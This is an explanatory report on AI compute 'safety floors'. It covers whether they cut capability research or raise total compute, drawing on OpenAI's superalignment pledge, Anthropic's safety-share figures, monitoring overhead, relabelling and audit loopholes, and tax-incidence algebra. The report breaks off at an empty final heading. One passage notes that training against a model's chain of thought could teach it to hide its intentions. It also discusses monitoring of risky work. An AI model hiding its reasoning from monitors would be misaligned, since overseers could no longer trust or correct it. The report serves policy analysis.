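# Whether AI safety floors cut capability spending or raise total compute budgets

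## What a safety floor is and why the size of the budget matters

A safety floor is a rule that requires an AI developer to devote at least a set share of its compute to safety research. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models, and people measure it in chip-hours or dollars. Researchers and policy groups have called for floors, or something close to them, of between about 5 percent and a third. OpenAI once voluntarily made a similar promise.

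Because the rule fixes a share rather than an amount, a developer can comply by moving chips from other work to safety research, by buying more chips for safety research, or by doing some of both. If it buys enough new chips, the other work need not lose any. Whether a floor slows the development of stronger models, and by how much, depends heavily on which option the developer chooses.

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, use their compute for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research trains stronger models and runs the experiments that lead to them. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm, though in practice what counts as safety research depends on the rule in question. Serving customers, also called external inference, means running finished models for outside users. *Safety Research and the Allocation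 of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), treats the three uses as competing for the same chips. At least one lab describes its compute in a similar way. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", though the same filing warns that if the company's needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them badly. Gan's calculations start from an assumed split in which a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

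### When a floor binds, and what it displaces

A floor binds when it is higher than the share the developer would otherwise choose. A lab that already gives 6 percent of its compute to safety research meets a floor of 5 percent without changing anything. But whether a floor binds also depends on whether it applies to research compute or all compute. Anthropic's safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to company figures that Gan cites. If research made up 55 percent of all compute, as in Gan's starting split, safety work would have used 3.3 percent of all compute, and a floor of 5 percent of all compute would bind.

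Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, excluding what it uses to serve customers, and gives 6 to safety research and 94 to capability research. A new rule then requires that safety research get 25 percent. If the total stays at 100, safety research rises to 25 units and capability research drops to 75, a loss of about a fifth. If the lab instead keeps all 94 units of capability research, those units must make up 75 percent of the new total. The total then has to rise to 94 / 0.75, or 125.3 units, with 31.3 going to safety research.

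| | Total research compute | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| Total stays fixed | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Total grows by 10 units | 110 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Capability research kept whole | 125.3 | 94 | 31.3 |

The last three rows all satisfy the rule, and an auditor who saw only the shares could not tell them apart. In each, the lab runs one unit of safety research for every three units of capability research, so a floor works much like a tax on capability compute.

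The table leaves out two possibilities. First, if capability research now costs more than it seems worth, the lab might buy less compute altogether. At a total of 90 units, capability research would get 67.5, so a fixed total is not the worst case for it. Second, the lab could take the extra 25.3 units from the compute it uses to serve customers. Capability research would then lose nothing, even though the lab owned no more chips.

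### What people have proposed

The oldest of the well-known numbers comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. Read literally, the pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, rather than a share of its future total. If OpenAI's compute had then grown fivefold, that amount would have been 4 percent of the new total, and the company could have met the pledge entirely from the added compute.

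OpenAI seems not to have given the team the promised 20 percent of its computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and it disbanded the team in May 2024. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, later told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources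 they needed.

OpenAI's account differed. In the summer of 2024, it told a group of senators that it would keep its promise of 20 percent for "safety-related research over multiple years", as paraphrased in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That category is wider than one team's work, so both accounts could be true. The New Yorker has since put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. These accounts rest on anonymous sources and the company's assurance, and no outsider has audited the figures.

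The refused requests suggest that OpenAI's managers were rationing a supply of chips they could not quickly increase between quarterly meetings. Over so short a time, giving more chips to one team leaves fewer for the others. The refusals don't show whether the same is true over two or three years.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) addressed the whole industry and public funders too. Its first version, as summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, called on both to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Science published the final version in May 2024, and the press release, carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gives the figure as a third of "their budgets" for assessing and mitigating risks. In both versions the third is a share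 of money, so a company could go some distance towards it by hiring people, without changing how it uses its chips. If the third applied to research compute instead, the lab with 100 units would have to cut capability research from 94 units to 66.7 at a fixed total, or raise its total to 141 to keep the 94.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, proposed a fuller design in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. The plan sets two minimums, both measured against all of a company's compute. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers, so that companies keep earning. The minimum for safety research would start at around 5 percent and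 rise to about 25, at which point about 5 percent would be left for capability research.

The floor would start low in case companies label capability research as safety research. The group expects most research to be a mixture of the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they count as safety research. A company that counted capability research as safety would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. At 5 percent, the group reasons, little would be lost even if all of the compute in effect went to capability research, and the government could adjust the publication rules until they worked before raising the floor. Companies could also comply by donating compute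 to outside safety nonprofits. The group recommends a pilot soon, with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, and would delay the full version until roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering.

### Where the fixed total comes in

Predicting the pace of AI progress from any of these shares also requires assuming that the floor changes how a developer divides its compute but not the total. Gan makes this fixed-budget assumption openly. In that model the three shares add up to one, so extra safety compute can come only from capability research or from customers, and Gan takes the total amount of installed compute "as given". The stated reason is that labs buy compute well before they use it; Anthropic reports that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments. This is a decent reason to think that the total cannot jump in the month a rule takes effect, but it is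 weaker over the two and a half years that Gan's comparisons cover, since a lab that sees a floor coming can order more.

The AI Futures Project also assumes a fixed total, though less explicitly. It says pacing frees up compute from frontier model development, which companies must then use for something else. When it estimates the effect of its minimums, it treats the rule as a change in shares. It gives capability research the remaining 5 percent and adds another 5 percent for what that research would learn from the published safety work. In a footnote, it adds that a safety minimum would be enough to pace the frontier without the customer minimum, if the government set it high enough. That must be right if the total is fixed, but if labs can raise the total in response, the minimum might have to be much higher. The group's list of possible rules also includes limits on the supply of compute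 and maximums in absolute terms. For example, a cap of 75 units on capability research would hold however much compute the lab bought.

A budget that is fixed in this sense can still grow. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes only that the rule doesn't change this rate. Anthropic's spending on compute grew about that fast from mid-2025 to mid-2026, which Gan treats as a fast case. At that rate, the lab that drops from 94 percent to 75 percent returns to its old quantity of capability compute in about two months. In Gan's equation, research speed rises with the square root of capability compute, so a 20 percent cut, from 94 units to 75, slows progress by about 11 percent. Growth also shortens delays. A lab that halves its capability research finishes 7.5 months late if its compute stays constant, and 4.1 months late if it keeps doubling.

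The proposals differ greatly in how far a lab could avoid cutting other work by buying more compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and follows Gan's split, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Under a safety floor of 25 percent of all compute alone, it can keep all its other work if its total grows to about 127 units. Under the AI Futures Project's two minimums together, capability research may take only 5 percent, so keeping 50 units of it would require a total of 1,000, and the lab would have to find customers for 700 of those. No plausible purchase would get it there quickly. The fixed-budget assumption therefore matters little for the full plan but a lot for the pilot, where the safety minimum might operate without the customer minimum.

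### Slower progress or more safety work

People may favour a floor because they want slower progress or because they want more safety work. If the goal is slower progress, the capability column of the table is what matters, and a lab that complies by buying enough compute to raise its total to 125.3 units defeats the floor's purpose. The same lab is the better result for someone who wants more safety work, because it does 31.3 units of safety research instead of 25.

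Both readings need qualifying. The second depends on the amount of safety research, but in Gan's model safety knowledge grows with the share of compute a lab gives it, so the additional 6.3 units would make no difference. Larger models may need larger safety experiments, which would support Gan's assumption, though a lab with more chips can surely also run more experiments. The first reading depends on slower progress being safer. Gan divides the danger into a part that comes with each gain in capability, whatever its speed, and a part that builds up every month a lab operates models at a given level. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level, but it also lengthens exposure to the second kind of danger.

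The AI Futures Project wants slower progress and more safety research, but it also argues that growing compute is good under the right conditions. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to stop improving AI software just before AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Compute keeps growing during the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth at a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project wants some capability progress in this period, because more capable AIs can do more useful safety research. It prefers that this progress come from chips rather than better algorithms, because algorithms leak and a secret project could use them, while inspectors can watch a data centre and soldiers can guard it. Plentiful compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods and make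 up the difference with more chips.

Forethought, a research organisation, objects that if the agreement broke down, all this hardware would speed up the self-improvement the two countries had feared, because they would resume racing with vastly more compute than they had when they stopped. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a danger, and its scenario includes an arrangement for destroying data centres if the deal collapses. It thinks such a mechanism matters less for domestic rules, which it does not expect to last long in any case.

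Early repeal of a floor is a separate concern if the floor has led labs to buy more compute. Suppose the lab in the example has increased its budget to 125.3 units when Congress repeals the rule, and it returns to spending 6 percent on safety research. It then has about 118 units for capability research, a quarter more than the 94 it started with. If its total budget had stayed fixed, repeal would only have returned capability research to 94 units.

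## How much extra safety compute a floor would require

A lab that wants to meet a safety floor without cutting other work has to multiply its total compute by at least the step-up factor, (1 − s) / (1 − f), where s is the share safety research takes now and f is the share the rule requires. This is because the lab's other work uses 1 − s of the old total and may use at most 1 − f of the new one. For the lab in the earlier example, which had to grow from 100 units to 125.3, the factor is about 1.25.

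The table gives the factor for several floors, again starting from 6 units of safety research in 100 units of research compute.

| Floor | Step-up factor | Safety research if the total grows to keep capability at 94 | Capability research if the total stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 (already met) | 6 | 94 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 10.4 | 90 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 31.3 | 75 |
| 33% | 1.40 | 46.3 | 67 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 94 | 50 |

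At a 5 percent floor the formula gives 0.99, but the lab already complies, so the factor is 1. The same is true for any floor at or below the existing safety share. Such a floor could still bind later. If the lab doubled its research compute and left safety research at 6 units, the safety share would fall to 3 percent, and the lab would no longer meet a 5 percent floor.

Dividing 94 by the factor gives the last column, so the factor also measures the loss under a fixed budget. The total compute the lab needs rises disproportionately at higher floors, with about 21 units added between 10 and 25 percent and another 63 between 25 and 50 percent. If capability research keeps its 94 units, safety research grows proportionally far more than the total does, becoming five times as large under a 25 percent floor and nearly sixteen times as large under a 50 percent floor.

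A mistake about the starting share matters most when the floor is low. If the lab gives safety research 12 percent, a 10 percent floor requires no extra compute, and the factor for a 25 percent floor is 1.17. If it gives only 3 percent, the factors are 1.08 for the 10 percent floor and 1.29 for the 25 percent floor.

### What labs give to safety research now

The starting share of 6 percent of research compute comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic's safety category included work such as alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and evaluations. Safety's share of the research done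 by AI itself was about 12 percent.

The two figures imply that AI-run research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. If it had used more, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If AI takes over more of the research and 12 percent of that part still goes to safety, safety's overall share will rise, and a 10 percent floor might stop binding without anyone deciding to spend more on safety. One week of data can't show whether this is happening.

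Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, the Reuters journalist Soni reported. If another 5 percent of research compute went to such projects, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 8.5 percent. Counting all of it would raise the share to 11 percent, and the lab would meet a 10 percent floor without changing its work.

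The share of compute also understates the share of effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models and that some of it depends more on people. The company would like other labs to publish comparable figures, though it admits there is no standard method. It plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor these measures. For now, the 6 percent is one company's own estimate for one week, and assuming that other labs are close to it would be risky.

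Even this single estimate has been reported inconsistently. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, said that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". Both the activity and the total differ from those in the original estimate. Someone relying on the report might conclude that Anthropic already meets a floor of 5 percent of all compute, but under Gan's assumed split it does not.

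Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard form for such figures. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. In their hypothetical sample disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse and 19 percent to serving customers, while 7 percent sits idle. The remaining 2 percent also serves customers, but it counts toward the capability total because the company later trains on the results. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

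In the sample, non-capability research makes up 4 of 68 units of research, or 5.9 percent, which is very close to Anthropic's figure. But the two categories differ. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities more than minimally, which is a stricter rule than Anthropic's. Their non-capability category can also include work unrelated to safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), for instance, does not count narrow product development as capability research. This is not a problem for a scheme that limits capability research, but a safety floor would need a separate category for safety, because otherwise a lab could meet the floor by improving its products.

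### A share of what

A floor of 25 percent demands very different amounts of safety compute depending on the total it applies to. Take the lab from the first table and add 80 units that serve customers, for 180 units in all. Suppose that a unit costs $10 million a year, so the lab's 100 units of research compute cost $1 billion. It also spends $500 million on research staff, of which $90 million pays for safety researchers. (The prices and salaries are invented.)

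If the floor applies to research compute, the lab would need 25.3 more units of safety research to avoid cutting other work. If it applies to all compute, safety research starts at 3.3 percent of the total, and the lab's 174 units of other work can make up at most three quarters of the new total. The new total would then be 232 units, with 58 for safety research, an increase of 52. Applying the same percentage to all compute therefore roughly doubles the extra compute required.

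A floor on research spending works differently because salaries count toward it. The lab already spends $150 million of its $1.5 billion research budget on safety, or 10 percent. To reach 25 percent with no cuts elsewhere, it must add $300 million for safety, which brings safety spending to $450 million and total research spending to $1.8 billion. The $300 million would buy 30 units of compute, but the lab could instead spend it on researchers and outside grants and comply without using any more compute for safety.

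| What the 25 percent applies to | Safety share now | Extra safety compute if nothing else shrinks | Fall in capability compute if the total stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 6% | 25.3 units | 20% |
| All compute | 3.3% | 52 units | 0 to 41% |
| Research spending | 10% | 0 to 30 units | 0 to 24% |

The last column gives ranges because the lab can choose what to cut. Under a floor on all compute, it could take all 39 units from serving customers or all of them from capability research. Under a floor on spending, it could cut capability salaries or capability chips. Under a floor on research compute, the lab can't spare capability compute by cutting customer compute or salaries instead, as long as research compute stays at 100 units.

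The unit of measurement matters even where everyone agrees on the base. Labs own several generations of chips, and older chips do less work per hour. If a lab gave safety research a quarter of its chip-hours, all on chips a third as fast as the rest, it would have only 10 percent of the lab's computing power for safety research. Dean and Larsen would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion rates. A rule written in dollars has a similar weakness, since someone must decide what an hour on a chip bought three years ago costs.

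### Whether monitoring counts

Much of a lab's work to prevent harm is routine protection rather than research. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training, announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

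That 20 percent is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total compute. If such a system covered everything a lab did, every 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would make up 20 of 120 units, or 16.7 percent of the total. That share would be 9.1 percent if the system covered half of the ordinary work, and 4.8 percent if it covered a quarter. If monitoring counted toward a 5 percent floor on all compute, a lab that monitored slightly more than a quarter of its ordinary work at this rate would meet the floor without doing any safety research.

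Counting monitoring as safety compute could also remove most of the extra compute that a high floor requires. Suppose the lab with 100 units of research compute monitored all of its research at a 20 percent overhead. It would then use 120 units, of which 6 would be safety research and 20 monitoring, or 21.7 percent in total. To reach 25 percent it would need about 5 more units, compared with the 25 that the first table implies. A law requiring "25 percent for safety" could therefore produce either a fivefold rise in safety research or a much smaller one, depending on whether monitoring counts.

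Existing schemes don't settle whether misuse classifiers and monitoring count as safety compute. Dean and Larsen list misuse classifiers separately from research, so the safety share in their sample is 4 percent of all compute without classifiers and 8 percent with them. Only the higher figure would meet a 5 percent floor. The AI Futures Project lists better monitoring of running models as one possible use of safety compute. But it also wants companies to publish the results, which suits experiments better than records of suspicious events inside a company's own systems.

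There is a reasonable case for counting monitoring, since it can prevent harm now and a lab that got no credit for it would have less reason to pay for it. But the lab in the example had its monitoring before the rule arrived, so counting it would reward the lab for something it already did. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) discuss a related problem in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which concerns laws that apply only to models or developers above a certain cost or amount of compute. They warn that vague accounting creates loopholes, and they want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risks. These aims conflict for a safety floor, because a broad definition leaves more room for loopholes and a narrow one penalises useful precautions that fall outside it. Separate minimums for research and monitoring would probably avoid the most serious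 of these problems, but would make the rule more complicated.

### Meeting a floor on paper

Labs can also comply by relabelling work they already do. If 19 of the lab's 94 units of capability research went to projects with some plausible safety purpose, reclassifying them as safety research would raise its safety share from 6 to 25 percent without the lab buying chips or slowing any work. The lab wouldn't necessarily have to lie, since reasonable people could classify mixed research either way. A higher floor makes relabelling more tempting, because a safety team that suddenly has to use five times as much compute may not have enough good experiments ready, while the capability teams will have plenty.

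Relabelling also makes it harder to tell how labs respond to a floor. Suppose a lab reports that its safety share has quadrupled and its models keep improving as fast as before. It may have increased its total compute to meet the floor, or it may have relabelled existing projects as safety work. To distinguish the two, an outsider would need to know the lab's total compute and what the newly counted projects involve.

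Even a lab that really expands the work that counts toward the floor may do so by taking compute from precautions that don't. Suppose the earlier lab, with 94 units of capability research, 6 of safety research and 20 of monitoring, faces a rule that requires 20 percent of research compute to go to safety research and leaves monitoring out of the calculation. The lab could comply by moving 17.5 units from monitoring to safety research, which would raise safety research to 23.5 units, exactly 20 percent of the research total of 117.5. Capability research would stay at 94 units, and safety research and monitoring together would stay at 26, but only 2.5 units of monitoring would remain.

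No lab has faced such a rule, so this worry is untested, but Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a reason to take it seriously. A developer that shares the concerns of the people pressing it will choose the precautions that reduce risk most for their cost. A developer that acts only under outside pressure will choose whatever satisfies the outsiders. Redwood argues that it is a mistake to think of this second kind of developer as having a general safety budget that a rule can enlarge, because the effort may go into safety theatre. The first kind would be very unlikely to gut its monitoring to satisfy an accounting rule. But a floor matters most for labs that would otherwise spend little on safety, and those seem more likely to be the second kind.

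Some precautions make capability research less efficient but don't count toward a floor because they aren't recorded as safety compute. The AI Futures Project gives the example of not training against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. It also mentions limiting the information that passes between AI systems inside a company. A lab short of chips because of the floor might be tempted to relax these precautions to recover some efficiency.

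### Publication, auditing and their limits

The AI Futures Project's main answer to relabelling is compulsory publication, but the group recognises that a company may refuse to let its safety team use the latest models and code if everything the team works with becomes public. The team's findings would then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government could then adjust the floor using these estimates. This would protect secrets, but it would require the difficult judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

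Westover and Sheffield prefer a strict definition. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, so that the definition holds up even if companies reframe their activities to avoid it. This is sensible for their purpose, which is to limit capability compute. But a safety floor with the same strictness would exclude some real safety research because it also made models better. Labs would then have to buy more compute for work that counts, or shift their safety teams towards topics with no commercial use. Some of the most practical safety work might get fewer resources.

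Dean and Larsen rely more on inspection. AI systems and people would classify the logged jobs, a third party would check the results, and each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random but weighted toward larger ones. If a company had relabelled a fifth of its capability research, some of it would very likely appear in the sample. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry penalties. Because the log covers all compute, auditors could also notice if monitoring shrank while safety research grew, which a list of safety projects alone would not reveal.

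Dean and Larsen list many weaknesses in their own method. Executives might deceive the auditors, or staff might deceive the executives. Companies could also exploit the definitions without lying outright, for instance by misclassifying capability work or having it done on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand companies that try hard to evade it, but they argue that further measures could hold the auditors' error to about 6 percent even against such companies. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an audit might be good enough for a floor of 25 percent but useless for one of 5 percent, because the possible error would exceed the whole requirement. This is a problem for plans that start with a low floor to learn how to enforce it.

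Auditors would also have to look for chips the company left out of its accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates checking that the compute auditors can see follows the claimed split from checking that there is no other compute. If a lab showed its auditors 75 units of capability research and 25 of safety research while running another 19 units of capability research elsewhere, it would appear to meet a 25 percent floor. Its true safety share would be 21 percent, and its capability research would still be at the original 94 units. A full inventory of chips would expose the hidden research. If the auditors published the total along with the shares, the inventory would also show how an honest lab had met the floor.

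## How a required share works like a tax on capability compute

A safety floor puts a legal duty on the lab, but it doesn't determine whether the lab cuts capability spending or raises its total compute budget. Economists face the same problem with taxes, and they use "incidence" to mean who bears the cost of a tax, as opposed to who has to send the money to the government.

US law, for example, splits payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, report that the standard view among economists is that employees bear all of it. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour and Congress imposes a payroll tax of $2 an hour, half on each side. If people would work the same hours for less, the wage can fall to $19. The employer then still pays $20, made up of $19 in wages and $1 in tax, while the worker takes home $18 and so bears the full $2.

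The split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1 percent. Supply elasticity, h, is the percentage by which sellers raise the quantity they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. In a competitive market, buyers bear 1 / (1 + e/h) of a small tax. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this result to Jenkin's work of the early 1870s. If e is 0.5 and h is 1, buyers bear two thirds of the tax. In the payroll example, the sellers are workers whose hours barely respond to pay, so h is close to zero and employers bear almost none of it.

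Jenkin also showed that a tax has the same effect whether the law makes buyers or sellers pay it. By the same reasoning, if Congress required cloud companies to set aside a quarter of every lab's order for safety research, the result in a competitive market should match that of a floor imposed on the labs.

The burden can also spread beyond the taxed market. Harberger (1962), in *The Incidence of the Corporation Income Tax*, treated the tax as a charge on capital used in one part of the economy. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, date modern incidence analysis from that paper because Harberger traced a tax's effects across markets. He concluded that owners of capital probably bear about the full burden, including those whose money is in untaxed businesses, because investors can move capital out of taxed businesses and so lower returns elsewhere. Chips can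 also move between buyers, so a floor that covers only frontier labs could change what a university pays for compute.

### The price of one more capability unit

If a unit of compute costs P and a share f of a lab's compute must go to safety, the lab needs 1 / (1 − f) more units in total to run one more unit of capability research. Each capability unit therefore effectively costs P / (1 − f). At a hypothetical price of $10 million a unit, a 25 percent floor raises the cost of each capability unit to $13.3 million.

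A 25 percent floor is therefore like a 33 percent tax, and people often confuse the two numbers. Fullerton and Metcalf compare an income tax that takes 33 percent of all income with a sales tax that adds 50 percent to prices. The government ends up with a third of the resources either way, so a taxpayer may be indifferent between them. Similarly, a floor of one third raises the price of capability compute by 50 percent, and a floor of one half doubles it.

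The lab in the running example already gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety. If it regards that as a normal cost of research, a unit of capability compute costs it P / 0.94 before the floor and P / 0.75 afterwards. The second price is the first multiplied by the same step-up factor, 1.253, so the floor makes capability compute 25.3 percent more expensive.

Unlike an ordinary taxpayer, the lab keeps the money, but it has to spend it on safety research. The burden is lighter if its managers think the additional research is worth something to the company. If they value each required safety unit at half its cost, the surcharge on a capability unit falls from 33 percent to 17 percent. The full 33 percent applies to a lab that sees the work as pure compliance.

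The proceeds also buy more of what the rule taxes. In the textbook case, the government spends the money elsewhere, so a tax on chips reduces the number of chips people buy. Fullerton and Metcalf note that their equations would have to change if the revenue paid for a project that used the taxed input. The proceeds of a floor always pay for such a project, because safety research runs on chips, so a floor, unlike an ordinary tax, can increase total compute.

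Fuel regulators have used a rule with the same structure. A low carbon fuel standard limits the average amount of carbon per unit of fuel, so a company can comply by selling less high-carbon fuel or more low-carbon fuel. Suppose a company sells 100 units of fuel that emit 100 grams each, and the standard requires an average of 90. If the company adds 25 units of a fuel that emits 50 grams each, the average falls to 90, but total emissions rise from 10,000 grams to 11,250. Holland, Hughes and Knittel showed in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* that such a standard could raise emissions in this way. When they simulated a national standard for petrol and ethanol in the United States, though, emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions. The possibility of a perverse result is therefore a reason to estimate the size of the effects rather than assume the worst.

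### When the total grows

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) had already modelled an AI race without fixing total compute. Each lab buys as much compute as it wants at a going price, then divides it between making its system perform better and making it safe. The model has no safety floor, and the price doesn't depend on how much the labs buy. Adding a floor and a price that varies with purchases takes only a few lines if the lab uses compute only for capability research and safety research, and if e and h stay constant.

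The algebra is simplest in log changes. A log change is the natural logarithm of the new quantity divided by the old one. For small changes it is close to the percentage change, and log changes have the advantage that they add up exactly. Write m for the step-up factor and p for the log change in the market price of compute. Then:

- The total is capability compute divided by (1 − f), so its log change equals that of capability compute plus ln m.
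- The price of a capability unit rises by p + ln m, so the lab changes its capability compute by −e(p + ln m).
- Suppliers respond only to the market price, so the compute they deliver changes by hp.

The compute that suppliers deliver has to equal the compute that the lab buys, which gives hp = −e(p + ln m) + ln m. Solving for the price gives p = (1 − e) / (h + e) × ln m. Putting this back into the other two expressions gives the results that matter here:

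- log change in total compute = h(1 − e) / (h + e) × ln m
- log change in capability compute = −e(1 + h) / (h + e) × ln m

If the total were fixed, the log change in capability compute would be −ln m. The burden ratio is the actual log change divided by this one, which gives e(1 + h) / (h + e). A ratio of 1 means that capability research loses as much compute as it would under a fixed total, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it loses half as much in log terms.

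In the running example, m is 1.253 and ln m is 0.226. If e = 0.5 and h = 1, the burden ratio is 0.5 × 2 / 1.5, or two thirds, so the log change in capability compute is −0.151. Capability compute therefore falls from 94 units to 80.9. Since it must be three quarters of the total, the total is 107.8. The next table gives results for other elasticities.

| Demand elasticity (e) | Supply elasticity (h) | Burden ratio | Capability units | Total units | Price of compute | Total spending |
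|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | very large | 0.5 | 84.0 | 112.0 | unchanged | +12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 80.9 | 107.8 | +8% | +16% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 100 | +25% | +25% |
| 1 | any | 1 | 75 | 100 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 71.7 | 95.6 | −4% | −9% |

The fixed-budget assumption is right in two special cases. When e is 1, the lab responds to more expensive capability units by cutting its purchases just enough to keep its spending the same, so it still pays for 100 units and uses 25 of them for safety research. When h is 0, suppliers can't deliver more compute at any price, so the total stays at 100 for every positive value of e. Gan holds the total fixed because labs commit to compute long before they use it, which is in effect an argument that h is close to zero for a while.

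Higher spending alone doesn't increase total compute. In the row with e = 0.5 and h = 0, the lab pays 25 percent more for the same 100 units, and the additional money goes to suppliers. A lab with e = 1.5 buys less compute than before, even if it has plenty of cash and easy access to chips, because less capability research seems worthwhile at the higher price. The total grows only if the lab is reluctant to give up capability compute and suppliers can deliver more. Determining how reluctant labs are and how much suppliers can deliver requires evidence about the AI industry, which the algebra can't supply.

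In the bottom row, capability research falls to 71.7 units, below the 75 of the fixed-budget case, and safety research reaches only 23.9. The lab cuts its total compute, contrary to the usual worry that labs will buy more to get around the floor. With e = 1.5 and unlimited chips at the going price, capability research would fall further, to 67.0 units, and the total to 89.3. When chips are scarcer, the lab's lower demand pushes their price down, so it keeps some of the chips it would otherwise give up. Abundant compute therefore weakens a floor's effect on capability research if e is below 1 and strengthens it if e is above 1.

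An ordinary tax of the same size would reduce the lab's capability research by less than the floor does. Suppose the government put a 25.3 percent tax on the lab's compute and spent the money on something that used no chips. With e = 0.5 and h = 1, capability research would fall to 87.2 units, compared with 80.9 under the floor. Chip sellers would receive about 7 percent less per unit under the tax but 8 percent more under the floor, because safety research adds demand for the same chips. Under the floor, the lab therefore pays 35 percent more for each capability unit, which combines the 25.3 percent in the rule with the rise in the market price.

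That price rise affects everyone else who buys chips in the same market. If the labs covered by the floor bid up the price of compute by 8 percent, a company outside the rule also pays 8 percent more and probably buys less, so part of the cost falls on AI work the rule doesn't cover. In the bottom row of the table, companies outside the rule get cheaper chips instead, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a floor to slow the whole field.

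The differences in speed are smaller than those in compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, the slowdown is 11 percent at 75 capability units, 5.5 percent at 84.0 and 13 percent at 71.7. The burden ratio is the same for speed as for compute, because taking a square root halves every log change.

A regulator could also choose a target for capability compute and work out the floor needed to reach it. If total compute were fixed, a 25 percent floor would reduce capability compute to 75 units. To get the same result with e = 0.5 and h = 1, the regulator would have to set the floor at 33 percent. With unlimited chips at the going price, it would need 40 percent. A regulator that didn't know the elasticities could instead adjust the floor based on results, and the AI Futures Project recommends something like this. It wants the government to learn to measure the capabilities of companies' internal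 models, perhaps with a combined benchmark score, and to adjust the required shares if progress is faster than intended.

### When a larger total is safer

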